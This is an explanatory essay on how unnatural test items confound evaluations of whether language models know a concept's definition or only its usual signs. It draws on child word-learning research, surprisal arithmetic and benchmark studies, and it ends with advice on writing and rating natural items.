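# Unnatural test items as a confound when testing whether AI models know a definition or only its usual signs

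## Tests that separate a definition from its usual signs

Some tests of AI language models check whether a model has learned the definition of a concept or only the features that its instances usually have. A model might label nearly every ordinary theft correctly because it has learned that theft means taking other people's property without their consent, or because it has learned that thieves wear masks and come at night. Both lead to the same answers on ordinary cases, so test builders write cases in which the definition and the usual features lead to different answers.

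Such cases tend to be strange, which makes errors hard to interpret. A model that gets one wrong may lack the definition, or it may know the definition but have been confused by an unfamiliar story. That confusion is a confound, meaning another cause that could produce the same result.

### Four theft stories

Suppose a test defines theft as taking another person's property without consent and intending to keep it. "Definition" here means the conditions chosen for the test, which may be cruder than the criminal law. The usual signs of theft, or correlates, are features that thefts often have but don't need to have, such as masks, stealth and darkness. A story may or may not meet the definition, and may or may not contain the usual signs, so there are four kinds of story.

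| Story | Usual signs | Theft under the definition? | Answer from the signs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At two in the morning a masked man climbs through a family's kitchen window. He takes their television without their permission and keeps it. | present | yes | yes |
| At Sunday lunch a guest asks her hosts if she may borrow their toaster. They agree, and she brings it back on Tuesday. | absent | no | no |
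| At Sunday lunch a cheerful guest unplugs her hosts' toaster in front of everyone. Nobody has said she may take it. She carries it to her car, waves and keeps it. | absent | yes | no |
| At two in the morning a masked man climbs through the kitchen window of his own house. He takes his own television and drives off with it. | present | no | yes |

The first two stories are congruent items, in which the definition and the usual sign give the same answer. The last two are decorrelated items, in which they give different answers. A model that relies only on masks and darkness gets every congruent item right and every decorrelated item wrong. It scores 50% on an evenly mixed test, but the gap between its scores on the two kinds of item is more informative than the overall score.

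An author can write a non-theft that looks suspicious by breaking any one condition of the definition. The story of the man with the television breaks the condition that the property belongs to someone else. If the television were the family's and they had given it to him, the story would break the consent condition instead. A theft without the usual signs is harder to write, because every condition has to hold in a scene that looks innocent. In both cases the author must state facts that a typical story leaves to the reader. Readers will assume that a masked man at a family's window lacks permission, but the toaster story would not read as a theft without its second sentence, because most readers would assume that the hosts had offered.

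The design also assumes that people agree on a concept's conditions, and for many concepts they don't. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Concepts*, lecture slides on early cognition, includes Robert Pond's joke that metallurgists don't know what a metal is because they can't settle how many metallic properties an element needs. Tests of language models often have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, and found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". With a concept like that, a wrong answer on a decorrelated item may only mean that the model and the test's author use the word differently. This is less likely with theft, lying and kinship, but still possible.

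### The same design with children

Developmental psychologists used this design on children long before anyone applied it to language models. Keil and Batterman (1984), in *A Characteristic-to-Defining Shift in the Development of Word Meaning*, tested how kindergartners, second graders and fourth graders understood several words. Some scenarios had a word's characteristic features (its usual signs) without its defining ones, and others had the reverse. Mollica, Wade and Piantadosi (2017), in *A Rational Constructivist Account of the Characteristic-to-Defining Shift*, quote one about a robber. A "smelly, mean old man with a gun in his pocket" comes to the child's house and takes the colour television, because the parents no longer want it and have told him he can have it. Adults feel strongly that this man is not a robber. Young children were willing to call him one, and in general younger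 children applied words to more of the scenarios that had only the characteristic features than older children did.

Kinship words show the same pattern. Mollica and Piantadosi (2021) summarise Keil's grandfather scenarios in *Logical word learning*. One man is nice and old but no relation, and another is a parent's evil father. Younger children (mean age five years and seven months) were more likely than older children (mean age nine years and nine months) to accept the nice stranger as a grandpa. The older children more often accepted the evil father, though some still made mistakes.

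How odd a decisive story has to be depends on the concept. Some had to be odd, such as the ones about an armed man who collects a television as a gift and a fairy-tale grandfather. But the MIT slides ask whether Pete, a teenager whose much older sister has just had a baby, is the baby's uncle. He is, though he looks nothing like the usual uncle, and the story is natural because plenty of families include a teenage uncle. The slides also ask whether Jane, who is friendly and pretty and walks out of a grocery store with a package of cookies she has not paid for, is a robber. That story is natural enough too, but many adults reserve "robber" for someone who uses force or threats, so a "no" could come from a reader with a stricter definition than the author's.

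A single child can go by the usual signs for one word and by the definition for another. This fits poorly with one older family of explanations for why children start with the signs, which holds that their minds change in kind as they mature, for instance by developing a capacity for abstraction. Mollica and Piantadosi propose instead that the learner's way of thinking stays the same and only the amount of data grows.

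Their simulated learner weighs competing rules for a kinship word. Some rules use personal features, such as "outgoing" or "small", and others use relations on a family tree, such as "parent of". To get realistic features, Mollica and Piantadosi had four people draw their own family trees and describe each relative, which yielded between 59 and 107 features per family. The learner then scores each rule h against the observations D by Bayes' rule:

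P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × ∏ P(d | h)

The first factor, the prior, is smaller for rules that take more steps to write down. The second factor is a product over single observations d. It favours narrow rules because a rule that covers |h| possible cases gives each one a probability of roughly 1/|h|, with a small allowance for noise. A simple, loose rule therefore starts out more probable than a precise one, but each observation raises the precise rule's probability relative to the loose rule's.

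For one informant's family, the best rules for "grandma" after three observations were "outgoing" and "nosy", each with probability 0.283. At the thirteenth observation, the leading rule was "parents' parents" at 0.289, followed by the correct "female parents' parents" at 0.268, and "outgoing" had fallen to 0.219. Rough arithmetic explains the shift. From the child's place in the family, "outgoing" covers four people (both grandmothers, an aunt and a cousin) and the definition covers only the grandmothers, so each correct use of "grandma" doubles the odds in favour of the definition. Ten such observations offset initial odds of about a thousand to one against it.

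The shift appeared for every word that Mollica and Piantadosi examined in this way, as it had in the 2017 study with two informants. The shift occurs only if the signs are informative but imperfect. If all grandmothers and no other relatives were outgoing, no observation would favour the definition, and the learner would never give up the simpler rule. Mollica and Piantadosi compared the simulation with children only in broad outline because they lacked detailed records of what any child hears. The simulation therefore shows that data alone could produce the shift, but not whether they do in children.

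### Why the decisive items are rare

A sign is worth relying on when it nearly always agrees with the definition. Only cases where the two disagree can show which one a learner is using, so the more closely they agree, the rarer the cases a test must use.

Surprisal puts a number on this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a text or to a token, a token being a word or a piece of one. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means half the probability; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sign and definition agree in 98% of all the cases of taking things that people describe in writing. The agreeing cases then outnumber the disagreeing ones by 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. If both groups divide into equally many, equally likely stories, and the model's probabilities match these frequencies,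 a disagreeing story carries this much extra surprisal:

log₂(0.98 / 0.02) = log₂(49) ≈ 5.6 bits

A situation where the sign and the definition disagree has higher surprisal than one where they agree, whatever words the author chooses, and awkward wording adds more. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the extra surprisal from the situation alone would be about 3.2 bits, and at 99.9% about 10. At 50% it would be zero, but then the sign would carry no information about theft (given as many thefts as non-thefts) and the test would be unnecessary.

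The overall rate of agreement can hide a large difference between the two kinds of decorrelated story. Consider an invented set of 1,000 written descriptions: 80 thefts with the signs, 900 innocent cases without them, 10 thefts without the signs and 10 innocent cases with them. Agreement is again 98%. After the mask and the window, theft is only eight times as likely as innocence, so the man's ownership of the television adds 3 bits of surprisal. After the cheerful lunch guest, innocence is 90 times as likely as theft, so the stolen toaster adds about 6.5 bits. The toaster story is much more surprising in this example, and a test builder who pools both kinds of story would miss that.

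A language model learns from text, so the frequency that matters here is how often people describe a situation. People often carry their own televisions out of their own houses, but hardly anyone writes about it, while a bizarre theft may get more newspaper coverage than a hundred dull ones. The true agreement rate for a concept is therefore hard to guess from everyday experience.

Researchers often report perplexity instead of surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, in nats:

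perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and a higher value means that the model assigned the text's tokens lower probability on average. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Because perplexity is an average over tokens, a rare situation may raise it only slightly. The 5.6 bits above, for a situation 49 times rarer, equal 3.9 nats. Over a story of forty tokens, that is about 0.1 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to only about 22.

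Language models give lower probabilities to true statements about unusual instances. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) used 565 items from ten categories, such as robins and penguins among birds, that people in an earlier study had rated by how good an example of the category each one was. The paper measured the log-probability that models including GPT-2 and BERT gave to the category word at the end of sentences like "A robin is a bird". Measuring only the final word helped keep the item's own frequency from affecting the result. Every model gave higher average probabilities for typical members than for atypical ones, and the rank correlations with the human ratings were between 0.24 and 0.41. A baseline that only tracks sequences of up to five words came close to several of the smaller neural networks, so part of the effect can arise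 without any concept of a bird. These models were far weaker than current ones, which may show correlations of a different size. A penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, so a low probability for "A penguin is a bird" is not evidence that the sentence is false.

### Two readings of an error

Suppose a model reads the toaster story and answers that no theft took place. The model may lack the definition and treat stealth as what makes a taking a theft, so it answers no because it found no stealth. Or it may have the definition but make a mistake because the item is unfamiliar, for example by assuming a permission that the story rules out. Both explanations predict high accuracy on congruent items and low accuracy on decorrelated ones, so the raw accuracy gap cannot distinguish between them.

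Correct answers are less ambiguous. A model that relied on masks and darkness would fail the toaster story, so a long run of correct answers on such items is strong evidence that the model isn't relying on those signs. It might still be relying on another sign, such as the mere presence of a sentence about permission.

Research on children faces the same choice. The MIT slides discuss the possibility that preschoolers' answers reflect familiarity, since a child who has to explain a word will give whatever example comes most easily. One child in the slides denies that there is an island in Ithaca because it isn't summertime there yet. The slides also report that preschoolers favour the characteristic features even in forced-choice tasks, where they only have to pick an answer. This addresses the familiarity of the child's own examples, but not the familiarity of the story. Mollica and Piantadosi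 consider whether children misuse words because they have trouble retrieving the right one or are making do with a small vocabulary, and argue that errors lasting until nearly age ten look more like incomplete concepts. The long timescale weakens those two explanations but does less to rule out the strangeness of the scenarios, because a ten-year-old has also had four more years of practice with strange stories.

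Bean and colleagues define construct validity, a term from test theory, as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. In test theory, construct-irrelevant difficulty is difficulty that comes from anything else. If the toaster story is meant to measure knowledge of what theft is, any difficulty caused by the bizarre lunch party is construct-irrelevant, and the resulting errors make the model seem to know less about theft than it does.

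Bean and colleagues describe the general version of this problem in language model benchmarks, where skills that a benchmark was not meant to measure can lower a model's score. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 21.1% require a particular output format, which can itself be hard for a model, and 40.7% use at least some constructed tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in invented conversations. They recommend testing the extra skill separately and adjusting the score for it. For the toaster story, the extra skill is following an improbable situation, so the baseline would be equally improbable stories in which the definition and the usual signs agree.

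## How unfamiliar items cause errors when the definition is known

A model that knows what theft is can still get the toaster story wrong, because it also has to understand the sentences, work out what happened at lunch, and keep track of who owned the toaster and who agreed to what.

### Unusual content, awkward wording and auxiliary demands

Unusual content is a situation that people rarely describe, such as someone cheerfully stealing a toaster in front of the whole table. It remains unusual even when the description is well written. Awkward wording is phrasing that a fluent writer would not use for the situation. It can occur even when the situation is ordinary, as when a burglary is described as "The man effected a non-consented taking of the television." Auxiliary demands are whatever an item requires besides the knowledge under test, such as counting, remembering a long passage or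 answering in a fixed format. Here, an item is "odd" if it has unusual content, awkward wording or both, so a congruent item can be odd too.

When authors write items with unusual content, they often add awkward wording and auxiliary demands. The toaster story needs a sentence to rule out permission, and a few more sentences like that would make it longer and stiffer. Strict control of word choice can also make the wording awkward. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether models could follow premises such as "If cats were vegetarians", which implies that families would feed their cats cabbages instead of fish. They took 128 items from an earlier psychology experiment and generated another 10,720, matching nouns and constructions across conditions. They acknowledge that this control made the generated set unnatural.

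The unnatural items were sometimes easier. When the second sentence began with "In reality", the right ending switched back to the real-world one (fish), so models should have chosen the counterfactual ending less often. GPT-3, the best of the five models, reduced its rate of counterfactual endings from 71.3% to 28.0% on the generated items, but only from 68.8% to 56.2% on the psychologists' items. Li and colleagues suggest that the generated sentences may have helped by putting more distance between the misleading word ("vegetarians") and the answer. The two sets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the wording, but a stilted item can evidently be easier than a natural one if it is simpler in some other respect.

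Auxiliary demands cause errors largely by accumulating. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count how often certain words occurred in a paragraph. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 95% of the tasks within five attempts when it had one word to count in a short paragraph. With six words and a longer paragraph, which made the task more tedious but added no new idea, it solved 35%.

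If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Suppose a model gets each relevant fact in a theft story right 98% of the time, and that congruent stories depend on two such facts and decorrelated stories on five. Its accuracy would then be about 96% on the congruent stories and 90% on the decorrelated ones, even if it understood the definition of theft perfectly.

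### Reading an item as its familiar neighbour

Such slips cause roughly random errors. Unfamiliar items can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer, the one that would be right for a similar-looking but more familiar item.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed this with single words. They took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to an implausible word with similar spelling, and enciphered the result by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode it. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. Replacing an implausible word with a likely one is usually useful, because most text that looks like a typo is one. But in a decorrelated item, the implausible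 detail often determines the correct answer.

Models make the same kind of error on altered versions of famous puzzles. Malek and colleagues made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each had an obvious answer. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can all end up maroon, because each purple one can meet a yellow one. The models did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions,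 where they often gave the original solution.

Malek and colleagues also included a control that shows the models could do the reasoning. They rewrote 64 of the easy versions in a new setting with the same logic, turning the chameleons into football fans who switch allegiance when they meet. Every model did better on these than on the edited originals, even though the football version is presumably less like any text the models had seen than the chameleon puzzle with one number changed. At least with these puzzles, close resemblance to a famous puzzle caused more errors than an unfamiliar setting did.

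The toaster story also resembles a familiar case. Guests often leave with something that belongs to their hosts, usually because they have borrowed it. A model that overlooks "Nobody has said she may take it" therefore judges a loan and answers "no", as does a model that only looks for stealth. Such agreement will be common, because the familiar case most like an item usually shares its usual signs and is usually an ordinary case, where the signs give the right answer. Counting how many wrong answers agree with the signs therefore won't reveal whether a model misread the items or relied on the signs.

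### Message and form

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a closely related problem in tests of grammar. Asking a model "Is this sentence grammatical?" tests more than its grammar, since a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" might know the grammar and still fail. Many researchers instead check whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. But a sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people seldom have reason to write it.

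Hu and colleagues put both factors into one formula:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is a string of words, m is a message a writer might want to convey, and g is 1 if the writer puts the message into words correctly and 0 if the writer makes an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. P(m) is how common the message is, P(g | m) is how likely the writer is to word that message correctly or make an error, and P(s | m, g) is how likely the resulting wording is to be s.

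To simplify the formula, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct rendering and that errors are rare, with probability ε. For a correct sentence s and a version s′ of it with one error, they derive:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

A is a roughly constant term that depends on how many errors are possible and how common the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m) and leaves only the drop in log probability caused by the error. The comparison therefore measures grammar if both strings express the same message, but otherwise it also measures which message is more common.

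Their example of a bad comparison is "Cordelia went to the store herself" versus "He went to the store herself". The first is grammatical and the second is not, but people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. Suppose the "he" message were 10,000 times as common and the error made a string 1,000 times less likely (both figures are invented). The ungrammatical sentence would then be ten times as probable, and a model that preferred it might still know the grammar. GPT-2 actually gives a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

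Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3. They predicted that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, because the sentences share a message. The correlation was strong, and it generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. They also predicted that the difference in log-probability within a pair would correlate with the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences, and that this correlation would also weaken as the meanings diverged. The correlation appeared in both languages, and it weakened in English but not clearly in Chinese.

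The last prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when all the sentences were pooled. Hu and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. That chance never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing, even after several corrections for length and word frequency. Within matched pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. The pooled scores alone would therefore understate what the models had learned about grammar.

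### From grammar to concepts

In a concept test, the message corresponds to the situation an item describes, and the form corresponds to its wording. An odd item can be improbable because of either one, and comparing a rare situation with a common one can lead to the same mistake as comparing "Cordelia" with "he". The formula doesn't cover auxiliary demands, which concern what the model has to do with the string after reading it.

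The analogy with grammar is weakest where test builders need it most, in keeping the message constant. A linguist can break a sentence's grammar and leave its message nearly intact, but nobody can turn a theft into a non-theft without changing what happened, and so the message. A test builder can choose two situations that are about equally common, but they will still be different situations. The analogy also has no counterpart to ε. An ungrammatical sentence is improbable because it contains an error, whereas a story about something other than theft contains no error and may be completely ordinary.

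Another difference is that concept tests usually ask a question and score the answer. A reader can find a story astonishing and still understand it, so a low probability doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. Misreading is one way it could. Hu and colleagues' error model gives a rough idea of when misreading would be reasonable, if one extends it from grammatical errors to slips of any kind. The reader has to decide whether the writer meant the odd message and wrote it correctly, or meant a familiar message and made one slip. The familiar message becomes the better guess when

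P(familiar message) / P(odd message) > K / ε

where K is the number of different slips that the writer could have made. If ε is 1 in 100 and K is 100, the familiar message has to be more than 10,000 times as common, a difference of about 13.3 bits. The decorrelated stories in the earlier illustration were only 5.6 bits more surprising than the ordinary ones. Turning the toaster story into a story about a loan would also take more than one slip. A reader who followed this rule would take the toaster story at face value, so a model that misreads it is correcting too eagerly.

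The chameleon puzzle with one changed number is almost identical to a text that appears all over the internet, so it would be fair to suspect a typo. Hu and colleagues exclude such strings from their derivation by assuming that no similar message is far more common. A test builder who makes decorrelated items by changing one word in a stock example will probably break that assumption.

### Impossible and merely unlikely events

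Experiments on event descriptions are closer to concept tests than experiments on grammar are, because the two sentences in a pair describe different events. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models, the oldest being BERT from 2018. Many of their pairs swapped the two participants, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability. When one participant was a person or animal and the other a thing, the swap mostly produced impossible events, and the models averaged 96% correct. People's plausibility ratings ranked all of these pairs correctly. When both participants were animate, as in "The nanny tutored the boy", the swap usually produced events that were only unlikely. On these pairs, the models averaged 78% and people 95%.

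Kauf and colleagues checked whether the gap came from animacy or rare words by testing another set of pairs, such as an actor winning either an award or a battle. These sentences also paired a person with a thing, but they used more common words and the odd version was unlikely rather than impossible. The models averaged 89%, below their score on impossible events, so the unlikelihood of the events seems to have mattered independently of animacy and rare words. Word frequency and sentence length also affected the probabilities that models gave to sentences, but had no detectable effect on people's ratings. Most of the models got "The lion chased the tour-guide" wrong, possibly because of the hyphen, and "The milliner adorned the fedora", possibly because few texts mention milliners.

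These pairs always compare a plausible event with a less plausible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) also compared possible but atypical events with impossible ones. Its English items varied one word in a sentence such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor". A patient or a guest could discover a cure, though neither typically does, but a medication or a stamp could not. Of these four words, only "patient" and "medication" are related in meaning to the rest of the sentence. Each English comparison used 154 pairs, and each Mandarin comparison used 57. The models were base models, which are trained only to predict text.

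Qwen2.5-7B, which Michaelov and colleagues tested in both languages, gave the possible sentence the higher probability at these rates:

| Possible word | Impossible word | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical and related ("doctor") | unrelated ("stamp") | 100% | 93.1% |
| typical and related ("doctor") | related ("medication") | 95.5% | 86.2% |
| atypical but related ("patient") | related ("medication") | 76.1% | no items |
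| atypical and unrelated ("guest") | unrelated ("stamp") | 78.1% | 51.7% |
| atypical and unrelated ("guest") | related ("medication") | 40.0% | 29.3% |

When the possible word was compared with "medication", replacing "doctor" with "patient" lowered English scores by about 19 points. "Patient" is still related to the sentence but is atypical. Replacing "patient" with "guest", which is also unrelated, lowered scores by another 36 points. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 98.1% with "doctor" to 79.4% with "patient" and 31.0% with "guest". On pairs like "guest" and "medication", no model scored above 43% in English or 50% in Mandarin.

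Larger models did no better on that comparison. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten sizes of the Pythia model family through training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose, but accuracy on this one never rose above chance. Models also did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Michaelov and colleagues describe this effect of word frequency as a possible confound for future work to study.

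In this experiment, possibility corresponds to the definition, and relatedness is one of its usual signs. The comparison between "guest" and "medication" is a decorrelated item, and the models followed relatedness. This could mean that they never learned to represent whether an event can happen, or that they do represent it but their sentence probabilities depend more on other things. Writers often mention diseases and medications together, and a model that predicts text well has to reflect that.

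The evidence does not settle the choice. Confusion that only added random errors would move scores towards 50%, but these scores were well below that, so something made the models favour the wrong word. Relatedness could have done this whether or not the models knew what was possible. When relatedness was equal, English scores were mostly between 70% and 80%, which suggests some sensitivity to possibility. But people rated the possible sentences as more plausible than the impossible ones, so a model that tracked only plausibility might score as well. Kauf and colleagues could also read plausibility from their models' internal activations with a simple classifier, so a model may hold information that its sentence probabilities reflect only weakly. Michaelov and colleagues tested only one kind of impossibility, in which a thing does what only a living being can do, and never asked a model outright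 whether an event was possible.

### Whether improbable input lowers accuracy

*Embers of Autoregression* tested this directly, using tasks whose instructions fix the answer, so the probability of a text shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues predicted that improbable input would sometimes reduce accuracy, but less reliably than an improbable correct answer would. GPT-4's results matched this prediction. It enciphered 21% of common sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones. In three other tasks (reversing word order, converting to Pig Latin and forming acronyms), the probability of the input made no statistically significant difference. The probability of the answer had large effects. GPT-4 deciphered messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

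Input probability had a large effect in one task, which asked for the birthdays of public figures. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the most frequently mentioned people and 23% for the least. McCoy and colleagues explain that a birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the model must have seen that fact in training, whereas a general procedure such as reversing a list can work on any words. By the same reasoning, a concept test that uses obscure instances will cause more errors than one that tells strange stories about ordinary things. A model that can't say whether a numbat is a marsupial may know what a marsupial is but little about numbats. The toaster story supplies all its facts, so improbable input alone should cause fewer errors there.

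Most concept tests ask for a "yes" or a "no", which are both common words. The larger effect of improbable answers could still apply if the model reasons in writing first, because it then has to produce improbable statements, such as that the friendly guest stole the toaster. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) raise this possibility in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* to explain their results with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy at deciphering messages ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The study did not vary the probability of the input.

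The o1 results also show that near-perfect accuracy can hide the effect. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer task. Its accuracy at sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order differed only when McCoy and colleagues made the lists harder by starting every word with the same letter. Equal scores on easy items are therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model handles odd and ordinary items equally well.

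Later studies find that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, though they measure something broader than the effect of input probability. Malek and colleagues included reasoning models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their tests. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that prompts asking for structured reasoning reliably improved results on altered puzzles but didn't close the gap. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, where models with explicit reasoning generally held up better. Counterintuitive problems may be harder for reasons unrelated to how often people write about them, and the famous answer to a puzzle becomes a tempting wrong answer when the puzzle is altered. None of these studies varied the probability of the input while keeping the reasoning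 and the tempting wrong answer the same. They show that reasoning models of 2024 to 2026 could still fail on unfamiliar versions of problems they could otherwise solve, but they don't measure how much accuracy such a model would lose on the toaster story because it is odd.

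## Writing and screening items for naturalness

The most direct remedy for odd items is to write more natural ones. A situation in which the usual signs and the definition give different answers has to be uncommon, but not bizarre. Test writers can first look for real cases and invent the missing ones, then have people rate and answer the items, rewrite or discard those that fail, and report how many they lost this way.

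### Real cases and famous exceptions

Court reports, local newspapers and advice columns contain many cases where the usual signs and the definition disagree, such as employees walking out with office equipment in front of everyone, or people climbing through their own windows after losing their keys. Some cases are harder to find than others, and examples of open theft take more searching than examples of teenage uncles. When a case is real, we know it can happen, and somebody has already described it in a normal way.

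The exceptions that come to mind first are usually famous, and a model may have memorised the answers. "Is a whale a mammal?" is a decorrelated item because whales look like fish, but so many texts state the answer that a model could give it without knowing what makes an animal a mammal. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) tested BERT and GPT-2 on 31 animals, using both singular and plural sentences. In one set of answers, "whales" were mammals but "a whale" was a fish, which looks more like partial recall of a phrase than use of a definition.

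Current models are unlikely to get whales wrong in either form, which makes the problem harder to notice. Memorised answers raise the score on decorrelated items and so hide a model's reliance on the usual signs. Oddness lowers that score and makes the reliance look greater than it is. If a test has both problems, the two errors could cancel out and leave a gap that looks reasonable but is poor evidence of how much the model relies on those signs.

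Choosing obscure animals instead brings back the problem with the numbat, so it is safer to describe an unnamed case and supply every relevant fact. Test builders should also search for each item online. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, found online 47% of the questions it sampled from TruthfulQA, a well-known test of truthfulness.

Another check is to have the model reconstruct the question. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer choices of medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, although their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. The check is only a proxy, because a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive choices. It also fails when every question has the same choices,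 so Nananukul and Kejriwal left out a benchmark whose answers are always "yes", "no" or "maybe". For a yes-or-no concept test, a test builder could instead show the model the first half of a story and see whether it supplies the actual ending.

### Rewriting a bad item

If an item writer can't find a real case, they need a story that explains why the usual sign is missing or misleading. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a dentist breathing helium, which is atypical but plausible. A fish throwing an elephant is neither typical nor plausible. Most readers can think of a reason for the helium, such as a balloon at a party. The item writer can state the reason in the story so that neither a person nor a model has to supply it.

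Here is a bad item, meant as a theft without the usual signs:

> At noon an individual, singing, openly effected the removal from a building of a monitor not her own, in the presence of eleven persons, none of whom had consented, and thereafter retained it.

The wording is the obvious problem, but it isn't the only one. An author could repair the item in five steps.

1. Check the answer. Eleven onlookers had not consented, but the item doesn't say whether any of them owned the monitor. The real owner may have given it to her the day before. The new version has to identify the owner and rule out permission.
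2. Explain the mismatch. It is unclear why nobody stopped her. People do carry monitors out of buildings at midday when they leave a job, and their colleagues tend to assume that it's all right.
3. Tell that story in ordinary words. "On her last day at work, Dana carried the monitor from her desk out to her car at lunchtime. A colleague held the door for her."
4. Add the conditions of the definition. "The monitor belonged to the company, which had asked her to leave it behind. She set it up at home and kept it."
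5. Cut the leftovers. The singing and the eleven persons were there to show that she wasn't hiding anything. The colleague at the door now does that job, and the reader has nothing to count.

The resulting story has a congruent partner that is identical except for the clause "which had told her she could have it". Both stories describe a believable last day at work, and the deciding fact comes at the same point in each.

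Fixing only the wording would have produced something like "At noon a woman sang as she carried someone else's monitor past eleven people, and she kept it." That sentence is easy to read, but the event it describes is as baffling as before.

The same method works for stories that look like theft but aren't. A man in a balaclava cycles home on a January night, realizes he left his keys at work, and climbs in through his own kitchen window. He takes the spare set from a drawer and goes back for his bag. The mask, the darkness and the window remain, and each has an ordinary explanation.

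### Rating plausibility and wording

Authors are poor judges of their own stories because they know what each one is for. The raters should therefore see the items in mixed order, without the intended answers, the models' results or any hint of which items are decorrelated. They should rate separately how likely it is that something like this would happen and whether a fluent writer would describe it this way. An item with low plausibility needs a new story, while one with low scores only for wording needs an edit, and a single "naturalness" score would not distinguish the two cases.

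Researchers already collect such judgements separately. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) compares language models' internal representations with human judgements. It uses one set of ratings for how probable a scenario is and another, covering 2,000 other sentences, that includes how grammatical each sentence is and how easy it is to imagine.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, provide a useful example of rating on a larger scale. Their benchmark puts AI models into 904 scenarios that test honesty, safety and similar behaviour. They recruited 100 people with AI experience to rate 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters for each scenario. The averages were:

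| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Is the user's intent clear? | 4.35 |
| Is this important for AI to handle well? | 4.23 |
| Does the scenario test the behaviour it claims to test? | 4.17 |
| Does the exchange feel realistic? | 3.91 |
| Is this likely in real use of AI? | 3.86 |

Petrova and Burden report an "overall realism" of 4.10, which is the mean rating across all five questions. Three of those questions aren't about realism, and the two that are received the lowest ratings. Petrova and Burden attribute the plausibility score to some scenarios being deliberate attacks on the model, which ordinary users seldom attempt. That explanation is fair, and the decorrelated items in a test of definitions can be excused in a similar way, but the confound remains.

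The builder of a concept test should report both ratings for each cell of the test (the four combinations of theft or no theft with signs or no signs), rather than an average over all items. Suppose that congruent stories average 4.5 for plausibility and decorrelated ones 3.2. With equal numbers of each, the overall mean would be 3.85, almost the same as in *Pressure Reveals Character*, and would hide the large difference between the two kinds of story.

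Five raters per story are enough for comparing cells but too few for rejecting a single story. If individual ratings of a story have a standard deviation of one point, the mean of five has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a story that scores 3.4 may be no worse than one that scores 3.9.

Reports of such ratings often leave out what a reader needs to judge them, though printing the exact questions takes only a few lines. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a review of how language researchers describe human evaluation of longer machine-written texts, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in full and checked them against 20 criteria. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the raters or justified the qualities they asked about.

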